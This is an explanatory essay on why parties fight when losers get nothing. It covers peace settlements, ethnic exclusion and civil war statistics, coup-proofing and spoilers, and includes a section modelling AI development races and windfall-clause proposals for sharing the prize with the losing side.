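The coalition could instead hand over the whole share at once, so that the Covenant need not rely on future payments. This works best for things the coalition cannot later take back, such as gold in a foreign bank. In the 1979 settlement that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, white settlers kept the right to British citizenship, so they could leave, and no later Zimbabwean government could take that option away. A province is less secure because the coalition's army could retake it. Handing over the share early also shifts the risk to the side that gives it up. In Fearon's 2007 model, a strong rebel group may take a generous first payment and then return to war.

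Another approach is to give a party the means to defend its share. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the Rhodesian rebel movements, said he would rather control the army and leave his opponent every seat in parliament than the reverse. Nicaragua's 1989 settlement promised the Contra rebels 23 zones, about a fifth of the country, which they would police themselves. It also left the Sandinistas in command of the army after they lost the election. Walter found that settlements with detailed arrangements of this kind needed only weaker outside guarantees, and that fighters felt safer when both sides kept weapons in plain view.

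Weapons that protect a province can also threaten its neighbours. An armed Covenant could attack first or demand a fourth province, so the coalition would need to keep its garrisons. A separate state would let both sides keep their armies, but governments rarely allow rebels to have one. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that settlement created a federation.

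A share that the coalition can cancel at will may prevent no more conflict than giving nothing, and may even leave the coalition worse off. *Autonomy Retraction and Secessionist Conflict*, a draft study of 347 ethnic groups, found separatist activity, peaceful or violent, among about 70 per cent of groups that had lost self-government, compared with about 30 per cent of groups that still had it and 21 per cent of those that never had it. A group that loses autonomy has a new grievance, and it often keeps the leaders and organisation it built while governing itself. But fewer than twenty groups had autonomy in each period studied, and governments may revoke autonomy where separatism is already growing.

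Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, analyzed peaceful claims and violence separately, using data on more than 750 groups. Groups that had lost autonomy were more likely to start making separatist claims. If the loss was recent, those claims were also more likely to turn into war, but older losses showed no such link.

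Sudan's 1972 settlement used most of these remedies. It gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed the rebels' safety, but he lost his throne in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president dissolved the southern government, and civil war returned that year. The south had gone eleven years without civil war, which is probably more than the rebels would have gained by refusing to sign.

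## Racing for control when the loser gets nothing

The Covenant may have a fair chance of reaching the capital first even if it has no hope of winning a war against the coalition. If whoever holds the capital can dictate the settlement, a party that expects no share has good reason to hurry. It doesn't need to attack anyone, although it might if it saw its rival about to win. The hurry is itself dangerous. Suppose the quickest way to take the capital's arsenal is to go in at night with torches, and a stray spark would blow up the city. In Fearon's model of war, each side bears its own losses from fighting, which gives it a reason to hold back. In this race, the careless party gets the full benefit of its better chance of winning, while an explosion would harm both sides and everyone else in the city.

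In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the loser gets nothing. Each side expects 50 points from racing and about 60 from a compromise, but racing is worth 50 only if it does no damage. If haste created a 20 per cent chance of an AI that ruined the future for both sides, racing would be worth only 40.

Tomasik compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. He adds that a real race would have many steps, such as decisions to acquire more resources, and that each side could respond to the other's previous step.

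### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *q* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

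A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that cares only about its own share, and would get none if it lost, has an enmity of 1. Promising the loser a share lowers its enmity.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level *q*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *qe*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *q* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

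With μ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model. So does keeping teams ignorant of every team's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can tell when cutting corners will decide the race. If teams know their own capabilities, telling them everyone else's can either help or hurt, depending on enmity and on μ. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely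 wins a race with many teams.

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, because racing is then no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, and it seems the better guide to a race that lasts for years.

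### How much the loser must receive

Suppose two equal teams race for a prize of 1, and the winner keeps 1 − *s* and gives the loser *s*. If both are careful, each expects 0.5, whatever the size of *s*. One team can cut safety, which raises its chance of winning to 0.6 but adds a 0.1 chance that both lose everything. It then expects

0.9 × [0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s*] = 0.54 − 0.18*s*.

With *s* at 0, cutting pays, because 0.54 is more than 0.50. Once *s* passes 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, it no longer does.

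If the loser gets nothing, a team would accept a risk of up to 17 per cent for the same improvement in its chances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The other team can do the same calculation. If both cut safety, and each cut adds its own 0.1 risk, their chances of winning are equal again and each expects 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. With *s* at 0, a team that went back to being careful on its own would expect only 0.36, so neither does. Being careful against a careless rival is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds 0.25. If *s* is between 0.22 and 0.25, each team is careful only if it expects the other to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind, in which states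 prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. It recommends a system for verifying that nobody is racing.

Verification can also reduce the share the loser needs. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a key question about any agreement between two rival states is how much a state improves its chance of winning by breaking the agreement first. If inspectors caught cheating early enough that cutting safety raised a team's chance only to 0.55, a team that cheated would expect 0.495 even with *s* at 0, so no share would be necessary. If cutting safety raised the chance to 0.7, the loser would need a share of 0.36.

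A losing team may also keep something even without an agreement. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the others, which would make racing less valuable than its supporters assume. But a team that wrongly believes the loser gets nothing will still cut corners.

For parties that find each other's values abhorrent, losing may be worse than getting nothing. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Suppose no one shares the prize and each team values a rival's victory at −0.5. Being careful is then worth 0.25 and cutting safety is worth 0.36, so the gain from cutting rises from 0.04 to 0.11. A guarantee that the winner will not do what the loser most fears might slow such a race more than money would.

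In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race over several rounds. Players could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers found no difference in caution between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although they had predicted more caution at the higher risk. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. The competitive structure was the same for every pair, so the experiment does not show whether giving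 the loser a share would have made players more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model with numbers closer to the AI industry, and suggests that sharing would help but leave much of the danger in place. In the model, three labs each keep a business if no catastrophe occurs, and compete for an extra prize that makes up half of the total value at stake. Gan assumes that a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the prize shrinks to a quarter of the total, the labs slow down and the chance falls to 49 per cent. A binding limit on every lab's research would lower it much further, to 6 per cent. These figures follow from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts.

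### Promising a share before the race is over

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any enormous future profits to benefit humanity. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. It would give away 1 per cent of profits above that, then 20 per cent, and finally 50 per cent of profits beyond a tenth of world output. A firm that made $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion that year. Signing early is cheap because few firms expect to earn so much. If the chance of such profits is 1 per cent, the present cost of the promise is about $650 million, even if the firm would then have to pay every year for ever.

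O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to address inequality and unemployment, though they also hoped that spreading the gains across borders would reduce international rivalry. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model to see how it would affect a race. The clause gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some extent, which makes losing less bad and lowers effective enmity. In their main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, each firm gains by pledging its whole windfall if it values donated money at least about 60 per cent as much as money it keeps. The lower risk of disaster is then worth more to the firm than the profit it gives up. The incentive to join is usually stronger in more dangerous races.

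A pledge on the scale of the 2019 example, in which the firm gives away about a tenth of its profits, would lower enmity much less. If firms value donations at 60 per cent, the formula in Bova and colleagues implies a reduction of only about 6 per cent. The ecologists and the welfarists might not value the donations at all if the money went to job retraining.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause could make winning more attractive to the people who run the firms, because they may control where the donations go. A chief executive who owns 10 per cent of a company could normally spend 10 per cent of its profits. If the company pledges half of those profits, the executive has 5 per cent to spend personally but may also be able to direct the pledged 50 per cent to favoured causes. Rivals with opposite politics would then have even more reason to fear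 losing. The essay's remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance.

Some newer proposals would share ownership instead of future profits. The US senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). In one survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported making the companies hand over half their stock to a public fund (covered in Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). This would share the gains with American citizens, but a Chinese lab that lost the race would receive nothing, so it would still have reason to race.

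*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. The leading countries have more to give up, although sharing might win them customers abroad. Labs could also share their research. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that a binding common limit would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and the findings they do publish reach foreign rivals too.

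### Whether the winner would pay

The power that makes the race worth winning may also let the winner break its promises, an extreme form of the commitment problem. Leike (2020), in *jan leike on the windfall clause*, pointed out that a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year, while the people drafting it today might have $10 million. A reader replied that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, and that a case eventually depends more on the judge and the evidence. Those limits help only while courts can still enforce a ruling against the winner.

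Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning how capable everyone was. But their result concerns firms still in the race, which benefit from the lower risk of disaster. A firm that has safely won has nothing more to gain from that lower risk, but still has to pay what it owes under the clause.

The value of a promised share is the share multiplied by the chance that the winner will pay it. In the two-team example, the loser must expect to receive at least 0.22 of the prize. If the teams thought the winner only 40 per cent likely to pay, a promise of half the prize would be worth 0.20, which is too little. Rival firms could instead own stock in each other from the start, which would be harder to take back than a promise of later donations. The essay on chief executives considers a similar idea, making investors in all the AGI firms the beneficiaries,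 but says this would probably break antitrust law.

### More entrants and less effort

A generous share for losers could also attract new competitors, since a lab with almost no chance of winning might join if second place paid well. In the Armstrong model with no information, the risk of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity doesn't reduce the risk if the number of teams doubles. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Neither model includes firms deciding whether to enter, so we can only guess how many a share would attract. The Windfall Clause largely avoids this problem because it pays people whether or not they compete. A treaty that gave benefits only to countries with advanced AI projects would encourage more countries to start one.

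Sharing also reduces the reward for effort. In the two-team example, the difference between winning and losing is 1 − 2*s*, which falls from 1 to 0.56 when *s* is 0.22. If the danger comes from speed, less effort is an advantage, though it would also delay any benefits from the technology. The more serious problem is that if only some competitors agree to share, investors would get higher returns from firms that had promised nothing, and those firms would then be more likely to win. Bova and colleagues avoid this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but any one firm can then block it.

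## Ethnic groups shut out of government and civil war

Governments have excluded enough ethnic groups from power since 1945 for political scientists to count how often such groups rebel. The best-known count comes from *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010). It uses the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which is the largest body of evidence for the claim that exclusion leads to violence.

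### Counting rebellions

Nearly a hundred specialists helped classify every politically relevant ethnic group in 155 countries for each year from 1946 to 2005. A group counted as relevant if at least one organisation claimed to represent it in national politics, or if the state deliberately kept its members out of politics. The specialists considered only executive power, meaning the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and the army. In a military dictatorship they looked mainly at who controlled the army.

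Groups in power either ruled more or less alone or shared the government as senior or junior partners. Excluded groups had no say in central government, though some ran their own region and a few had declared their territory independent. Powerless groups had no influence in central or regional government, and the state actively kept discriminated groups in that position.

A conflict counted as starting when fighting between the government and an armed organisation killed at least 25 people in a year. The organisation had to pursue ethnic aims and recruit mainly from its own ethnic group. Riots, pogroms and massacres of unarmed people did not count. The table gives the results in group-years (one group observed for one year).

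| Status of the group | Rate per year | Conflicts begun | Group-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared its territory independent | 3.99% | 19 | 476 |
| Excluded and discriminated against | 0.93% | 42 | 4,506 |
| Excluded and powerless | 0.60% | 45 | 7,482 |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34% | 18 | 5,357 |
| Senior partner in government | 0.31% | 9 | 2,884 |
| Runs its own region | 0.24% | 13 | 5,433 |
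| Rules alone or dominates | – | none, by definition | 3,381 |

Across all 29,519 group-years, excluded groups began a conflict in 0.66 per cent of years and groups in power in 0.23 per cent. But the lower figure includes groups that ruled alone and could not rebel against themselves. The higher one includes separatists, who had often excluded themselves, and autonomous groups, which have a share in the sense used here. In a fairer comparison, groups without a share (the powerless and discriminated) began a conflict in 0.73 per cent of years, about two and a half times the rate of 0.29 per cent for groups with one (the partners and autonomous groups).

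Even so, excluded groups began no conflict in more than 99 per cent of years. If the yearly risks stayed constant for three decades, about 20 per cent of excluded groups would rebel at some point, compared with about 8 per cent of included groups. In most years, most excluded groups either expected to lose more by fighting than by submitting or could not organise a revolt. The raw rates alone do not refute critics such as Fearon, who had argued that ethnic grievances are far too common to explain something as rare as civil war, and that weak states and lootable resources explain it better.

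### Which excluded groups fight

Cederman and colleagues examined which groups rebelled, adjusting for national income, population and the time since the last conflict. They left out years of ongoing war, so their results cover how wars start but not how to settle with groups already fighting. At every level of income, groups excluded from government were about three times as likely to rebel as groups that shared power. The absolute difference was largest in poor countries, where the state controls most of the jobs and money worth having.

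A recent loss of power raised the risk of rebellion even more than exclusion itself did. A group that had lost status within the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel, perhaps for the same reasons as groups that lose their autonomy. Each earlier conflict fought in a group's name roughly doubled the risk, but this effect disappeared when the researchers compared groups only within the same country.

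Larger excluded groups were also more likely to rebel, with roughly 28 per cent higher odds for a group twice the size of another. This fits the bargaining model, in which a better chance of winning raises a party's reservation value. Among groups already in government, size made no detectable difference.

Regional autonomy had the lowest rate of all, slightly below that of partners in central government. The evidence that autonomy itself produced the peace, and is therefore worth offering, is weaker than it looks from the table. After controlling for size, income and past conflict, autonomous groups were not statistically distinguishable from powerless ones. Only discriminated and separatist groups were clearly more dangerous than autonomous ones. A government may be able to avoid much of the risk by ending active discrimination, which is a smaller concession than giving up a region.

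Sharing power does not always prevent war. Groups that already had a share of power began 27 of the conflicts. Ten of these were separatist, and typically a radical faction rejected a deal that other leaders of its group had accepted. The Albanian rebels in Macedonia and the United Liberation Front of Assam, in India, were such factions. If the Covenant's bishops joined the cabinet, its young fighters might conclude that the bishops had betrayed them.

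### Whether exclusion causes the wars

Governments choose which groups to exclude, and the risk of rebellion may influence their choice. If they bring groups that are likely to rebel into the cabinet and leave out those that are unlikely to, the excluded groups are already unusually peaceful, and the figures understate the harm of exclusion. The figures overstate that harm if governments shut out the groups they fear most.

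Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, looked for a reason, unrelated to readiness to fight, why some groups held power at independence. They found one in the different ways Britain and France ruled their colonies. British officials tended to govern remote peoples through traditional rulers, who kept their followings and could use them to win a place in government when the British left. French officials weakened traditional rulers and concentrated decisions in the colonial centre. Living far from the coast therefore hurt a group's chances of entering government less in a British colony than in a French one.

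The researchers used this difference to predict which groups would gain power, then estimated how the predicted part of inclusion affected later conflict. The prediction was based on geography and which empire had colonized the country, so a government's private fears about a group should not influence it. Inclusion reduced conflict by more in this estimate than in ordinary comparisons, which would mean that governments had generally included the more dangerous groups.

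The method works only if the colonial difference affected later wars solely by changing who entered government. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025), a study of 15 cases of civil war, calls this assumption doubtful. Strong local rulers may also have settled village disputes before they grew into rebellions, in which case the method overstates how much inclusion prevented war.

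Another critic, McAlexander, compared British colonies with one another in 2020. He measured indirect rule by the share of court cases heard by customary courts, and found the opposite of what the original argument seemed to predict about which groups gained power. He attributed the difference between the empires to policies at the time of decolonisation. Wucherpfennig and Cederman reply in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* that a single figure for a whole colony cannot show which groups had traditional rulers in charge. They add that remoteness led the British to rule indirectly, which distorts any attempt to separate remoteness from indirect rule.

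They also ran a new test on 111 African groups, replacing distance from the coast with whether a group had its own state before colonisation. Groups that had one were more likely to enter government under the British, but earlier statehood made no clear difference under the French. An ordinary estimate found almost no effect of inclusion on conflict, while the corrected estimate found a large reduction. The corrected estimate is fragile because the interaction between British rule and earlier statehood is not statistically significant in the model that produces it, and Wucherpfennig and Cederman call the result preliminary. Inclusion probably does lower the risk of war, but its true effect could be much smaller or larger than the simple rates imply.

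### How exclusion turns into war

Statistics on hundreds of groups cannot show whether anyone took up arms because of exclusion. The 2025 study looked for this directly by tracing the events that led to war for excluded groups that first took up arms after 1990 and fought in a major civil war by 2021. In nine of the 15 cases, members of the group had publicly made demands about their exclusion, the government had failed to meet them consistently, and war had followed.

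In six of those nine, the government made no concessions and used violence against the group as a whole. Nepal's police launched an operation against left-wing radicals in November 1995, in which they arrested people at random, tortured and killed in indigenous districts. Support for the Maoists rose there, and their war began the following year. In Kosovo, the authorities arrested or interrogated more than 500,000 Albanians, half of the adult Albanian population, in the eight years after the protests of 1981. Many who later founded the Kosovo Liberation Army spent time in prison in those years.

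Indiscriminate violence removes the incentive to submit. If the coalition arrests Covenant farmers whether or not they support the rebels, a farmer is no safer staying at home and may fight even when the odds are poor.

The other three governments mixed concessions with force. Boris Yeltsin's Russian government backed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudaev, then proclaimed martial law when Dudaev declared independence in 1991. Russia flew in paratroopers, who surrendered without a fight because the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had ordered the army to stay neutral. Chechnya was independent in practice until Russia invaded in 1994. Georgia gave the Abkhazians a majority of seats in their regional parliament, but the deal collapsed amid Georgian infighting. Bosnia's leader agreed to self-governing ethnic territories and then backed out. In each case the concessions helped the group to organise,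 and the government's hostility convinced the group that it would need force to get the rest of what it wanted.

A coalition that gives the Covenant a province and then harasses it could therefore do worse than one that gives nothing. But the study included no excluded groups that stayed at peace, so it cannot show how often mixed policies or harsh repression succeed. Seven of the nine governments also had weak security forces, and several used militias or untrained police because they could not find the actual rebels. A state with good intelligence and disciplined police might have avoided war without making concessions.

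In the remaining six cases, war came first and led to the exclusion. Rwanda's Hutu leaders were in power when civil war began in 1990 and lost power in 1994, when a Tutsi-led army conquered the country. Their soldiers regrouped in Zaire and kept fighting. The Lari and Bakongo of Congo-Brazzaville also lost office by losing a war. Three more cases, the Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks, come from Afghanistan's long civil war, so the six are not really independent examples.

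Iraq is harder to classify. Sunni insurgents were fighting by mid-2003, more than a year before the main Sunni party left the cabinet. Two major motives were resistance to the American-led occupation and fear of future Shia domination. The study treats this as evidence against the grievance theory, which concerns exclusion that has already happened. The case partly supports the strategic argument, which requires only that a group expects to be excluded.

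Removing the ambiguous cases from an earlier statistical analysis somewhat weakened the link between exclusion and civil war, but the link remained significant.

### Coups against rebellions

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, argues that rulers in much of sub-Saharan Africa exclude ethnic groups from government to protect themselves from coups, even if doing so makes rebellion more likely. Leaders who seize power together share control of the soldiers. None can credibly promise not to use those soldiers against the others, so each places trusted relatives and friends in key posts. The others see this as preparation for an attack. The ruler then purges his partners before they can strike, and accepts the risk that they will return as rebels.

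Roessler used the Ethnic Power Relations data and his own records of who plotted coups and rebellions, and found that exclusion lowered the risk of a coup but raised the risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to purge the allies who had helped them to power. In the first three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as when they had been at the top of the regime. Some of that increase may have arisen because rulers correctly guessed which allies were already planning to move against them and purged those allies.

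In a review of Roessler's later book on this subject, Hendrix describes the choice as a trap. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Laurent Kabila's ruling coalition broke down in 1998, and the war that followed lasted until 2003. Roessler also traces the war in Darfur to the breakdown of Sudan's Islamic Movement.

A hypothetical example shows why a ruler may prefer the option more likely to lead to violence. Suppose excluding the Covenant creates a 20 per cent chance of rebellion, and one rebellion in ten overthrows the government. The ruler then has a 2 per cent chance of losing power. Giving the Covenant command of the capital's garrison cuts the chance of rebellion to 5 per cent but adds an 8 per cent chance of a coup, and half of all coups succeed. The chance of any violence falls from 20 to about 13 per cent, but the ruler's chance of losing power rises to 4.5 per cent. Exclusion is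 therefore safer for the ruler, while villagers far from the palace suffer most of the harm.

The comparison between included and excluded groups also omits some coups, because its data don't count a coup that kills fewer than 25 people as a conflict, even if it brings down the government. The low conflict rate for power-sharing partners therefore leaves out some of what rulers fear most about sharing power.

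Protecting a regime from its own army can also make rebellion harder to defeat. *Trading coups for civil war* (Jonathan Powell, 2014; not the Powell who theorized commitment problems) argues that African leaders built up the forces that guard against coups and neglected the regular troops who would have to fight rebels. Purged officers also take their skills and followers to the opposition.

### When a share makes the rival too strong

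In 1979 a peace deal in Chad divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The parties were supposed to merge their armies, but before they did, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) uses this case to introduce a model in which a share of power strengthens the party that receives it.

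In the model, a ruler and an opposition divide an income of 1 in each period. The opposition can revolt only in some periods, so a promise of occasional handouts may not satisfy it. The ruler can offer a permanent share, such as seats in the cabinet, but this raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt from *p* to *p*′. A revolt destroys a fraction *d* of all later income. Once it has the share, the opposition can demand *p*′(1 − *d*) on average, because it could get that much by fighting. That leaves the ruler with 1 − *p*′(1 − *d*). If he refuses to share and faces a revolt at once, he expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). He prefers the revolt if

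(*p*′ − *p*)(1 − *d*) > *d*.

This has the same form as the condition for preventive war, except that here the share itself causes the shift in power. With *d* at 0.20, the limit is again 25 percentage points. Suppose the Covenant has a 40 per cent chance of winning a revolt now and would have a 70 per cent chance if it held posts in the army. Sharing leaves the ruler with 0.44 and fighting gives him 0.48, so he fights. If the Covenant could bind itself to ask for only 0.40, the ruler would keep 0.60, and both would do better than by fighting, which would give the Covenant 0.32.

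Even a ruler who is willing to share power may delay. In some versions of the model, the opposition sometimes accepts temporary payments while it waits for a better deal. The ruler gambles that it will wait a little longer, and it revolts if he is wrong.

The extra strength can also deter the ruler from taking the share back, as with an armed province. Money and public jobs don't put anyone in command of troops, but the ruler can withdraw these benefits more easily. African leaders often compromise by bringing rivals into the cabinet while keeping the defence ministry for themselves or their own party.

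*The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (Paine 2020) describes when rulers share power with rival groups, which depends largely on how well they can guard against coups. The faction that took control of Angola at independence knew that excluding its rivals would almost certainly mean continued rebellion, but it saw a coup as the more immediate danger and fought for decades instead of sharing power. Rulers may also have little choice but to share power if a group is already entrenched. Nigeria's first government after independence tolerated a shaky deal with members of an ethnic minority it regarded as rivals, because trying to remove them would probably have set off a coup or a rebellion.

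A common enemy can make sharing power safer. Malaysian business elites feared communist rule, and white South Africans under apartheid feared rule by the African majority, so neither group had much reason to weaken the government from inside. In South Africa, sharing power among whites therefore made it easier to exclude most of the population from government.

Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that without outside enforcement or strong institutions, power sharing lasts only if both the ruling group and its rival could credibly threaten to retake the capital after losing power. The rival's strength leads the ruling group to accept the risk of a coup, and the ruling group's own strength deters the rival from attempting one. On this account, a ruling group is unlikely to share power voluntarily with a weak group, however much that group resents its exclusion.

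Shared experience may sometimes create the missing trust. Meng and Paine note in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last a long time. Their leaders had to give commanders real authority to win a long war, and their shared history made later promises believable. Roessler's purged allies had also taken power together, so joint victory is evidently not enough. The fighting may also need to be long and intense. A coalition that has just refused the Covenant any share has no such history with it.

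## Armed groups left out of peace agreements

The statistics on ethnic groups describe how wars start. Once a war is under way, the group that negotiators might leave out already has fighters in the field, and it may have committed atrocities that make the other parties unwilling to negotiate with it. If everyone else is ready to sign, leaving it out may also be the only way to get an agreement.

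Most later research takes the term "spoiler" from Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997). A spoiler is a leader or faction that uses violence to undermine a negotiated peace. The term applies only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a deal.

### Three types and their remedies

A limited spoiler wants something that a settlement could include, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make great sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power, often to remake society, and no losses will change its mind. A greedy spoiler expands its aims when it expects to lose little by fighting and reduces them when fighting looks dangerous.

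Stedman recommends a different response to each type of spoiler. The outside powers overseeing a peace process can win over a limited spoiler by inducement, giving it what it asks for, if the other parties can accept the demand. Inducement alone would encourage a greedy spoiler to ask for more, so it needs socialisation, in which the overseers set rules of conduct, reward or punish the group according to those rules, and keep trying to persuade its leaders and supporters to accept them. A total spoiler would use any concession to fight, so outsiders have to coerce it. They can defeat it or use what Stedman calls the departing-train strategy, in which the other parties go ahead with the peace process on a fixed timetable while peacekeepers protect them and foreign governments cut off the spoiler's money and weapons.

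Spoilers outside an agreement, whether they were shut out or refused to join, tend to attack openly. They assassinate moderates and time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks. Spoilers inside an agreement sign it, cheat quietly and keep their violence low as long as the deal strengthens them. If the Covenant is a total spoiler, giving it cabinet seats would not remove the danger and might make it harder to see.

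### What the spoilers were offered

RENAMO, a rebel movement that apartheid South Africa had trained, killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight, and some called it the Khmer Rouge of Africa. It signed a peace agreement with Mozambique's government in October 1992 but soon stopped cooperating for three months. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had $15 million from Italy to turn RENAMO into a political party, and he used the money to reward each step towards compliance. Leaders of neighbouring countries received its chief, Afonso Dhlakama, as a national politician, a status he badly wanted.

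RENAMO kept making new demands, and Ajello granted several that were not in the agreement. His threat to withdraw the peacekeepers worked in 1993 but became less credible as the 1994 election approached, because the UN had spent $800 million and was unlikely to leave before the vote. When Dhlakama tried to boycott the election, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned him that they would not accept any obstruction. RENAMO ran, lost, and took its seats in parliament. It resumed armed attacks in 2013 and signed a new peace agreement in 2019, but the first settlement had given Mozambique about two decades without civil war.

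Angola's 1991 peace agreement called for a winner-take-all election, so the rebel movement UNITA was guaranteed nothing if it lost. Both sides had vetoed power-sharing because they expected to win. By the vote in September 1992, UNITA's army was still disciplined, while desertion and drunkenness had weakened the government's. Generals had told UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, that a surprise attack could take the country. He trailed by 40 per cent to 49.5 in the first round of the presidential election, alleged fraud that international observers did not find, and went back to war. The United States and South Africa then pressed for a power-sharing deal to satisfy him. He returned to negotiations only in November 1993, after the government had regained ground and the UN had imposed sanctions, by which time 300,000 Angolans had died.

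Stedman classes UNITA as greedy and considers Angola a failure of inducement. But most of the power-sharing offers came after Savimbi had started winning the war, and from governments that had not threatened force. In September 1992 Savimbi had to choose between a probable defeat at the polls, with no guaranteed office, and a war he thought he could win. The case therefore shows little about what a guaranteed share of power in 1991 would have done. Later experience suggests it might not have prevented war, since a second agreement, signed in Lusaka in 1994, did give UNITA ministries and provincial governorships, and full-scale war still returned in 1998.

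In Rwanda, the negotiators offered no place to the CDR, the main Hutu extremist party. The Arusha Accords of August 1993 were a settlement between the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles. They gave the RPF half the officer posts and 40 per cent of the other places in a merged army. The United States and France wanted to include the CDR, but the RPF vetoed any role for it in government because the CDR was not an independent party and its belief in ethnic superiority contradicted the settlement.

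Both signatories counted on a strong UN force to contain the extremists, but the UN sent fewer troops than its own commander thought necessary. In January 1994 the commander warned headquarters that militias were training for genocide. The UN later threatened to leave unless the parties carried out the accords. The threat helped persuade President Juvénal Habyarimana to agree on 6 April to install the new government. He died that night when attackers shot down his plane. The extremists took the same threat as a sign that nobody would stop them. More than 800,000 people died in less than three months.

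Stedman considers the CDR a total spoiler that no offer could have satisfied. Nobody tested this, but a few cabinet seats for the party would probably not have been enough. The plotters named in the January warning included the president's wife, his advisers and members of his guard, all from the side that had signed the accords. Many of them stood to lose power whether or not the CDR had a minister. The more obvious mistake was to exclude an armed faction without sending a force that could contain it.

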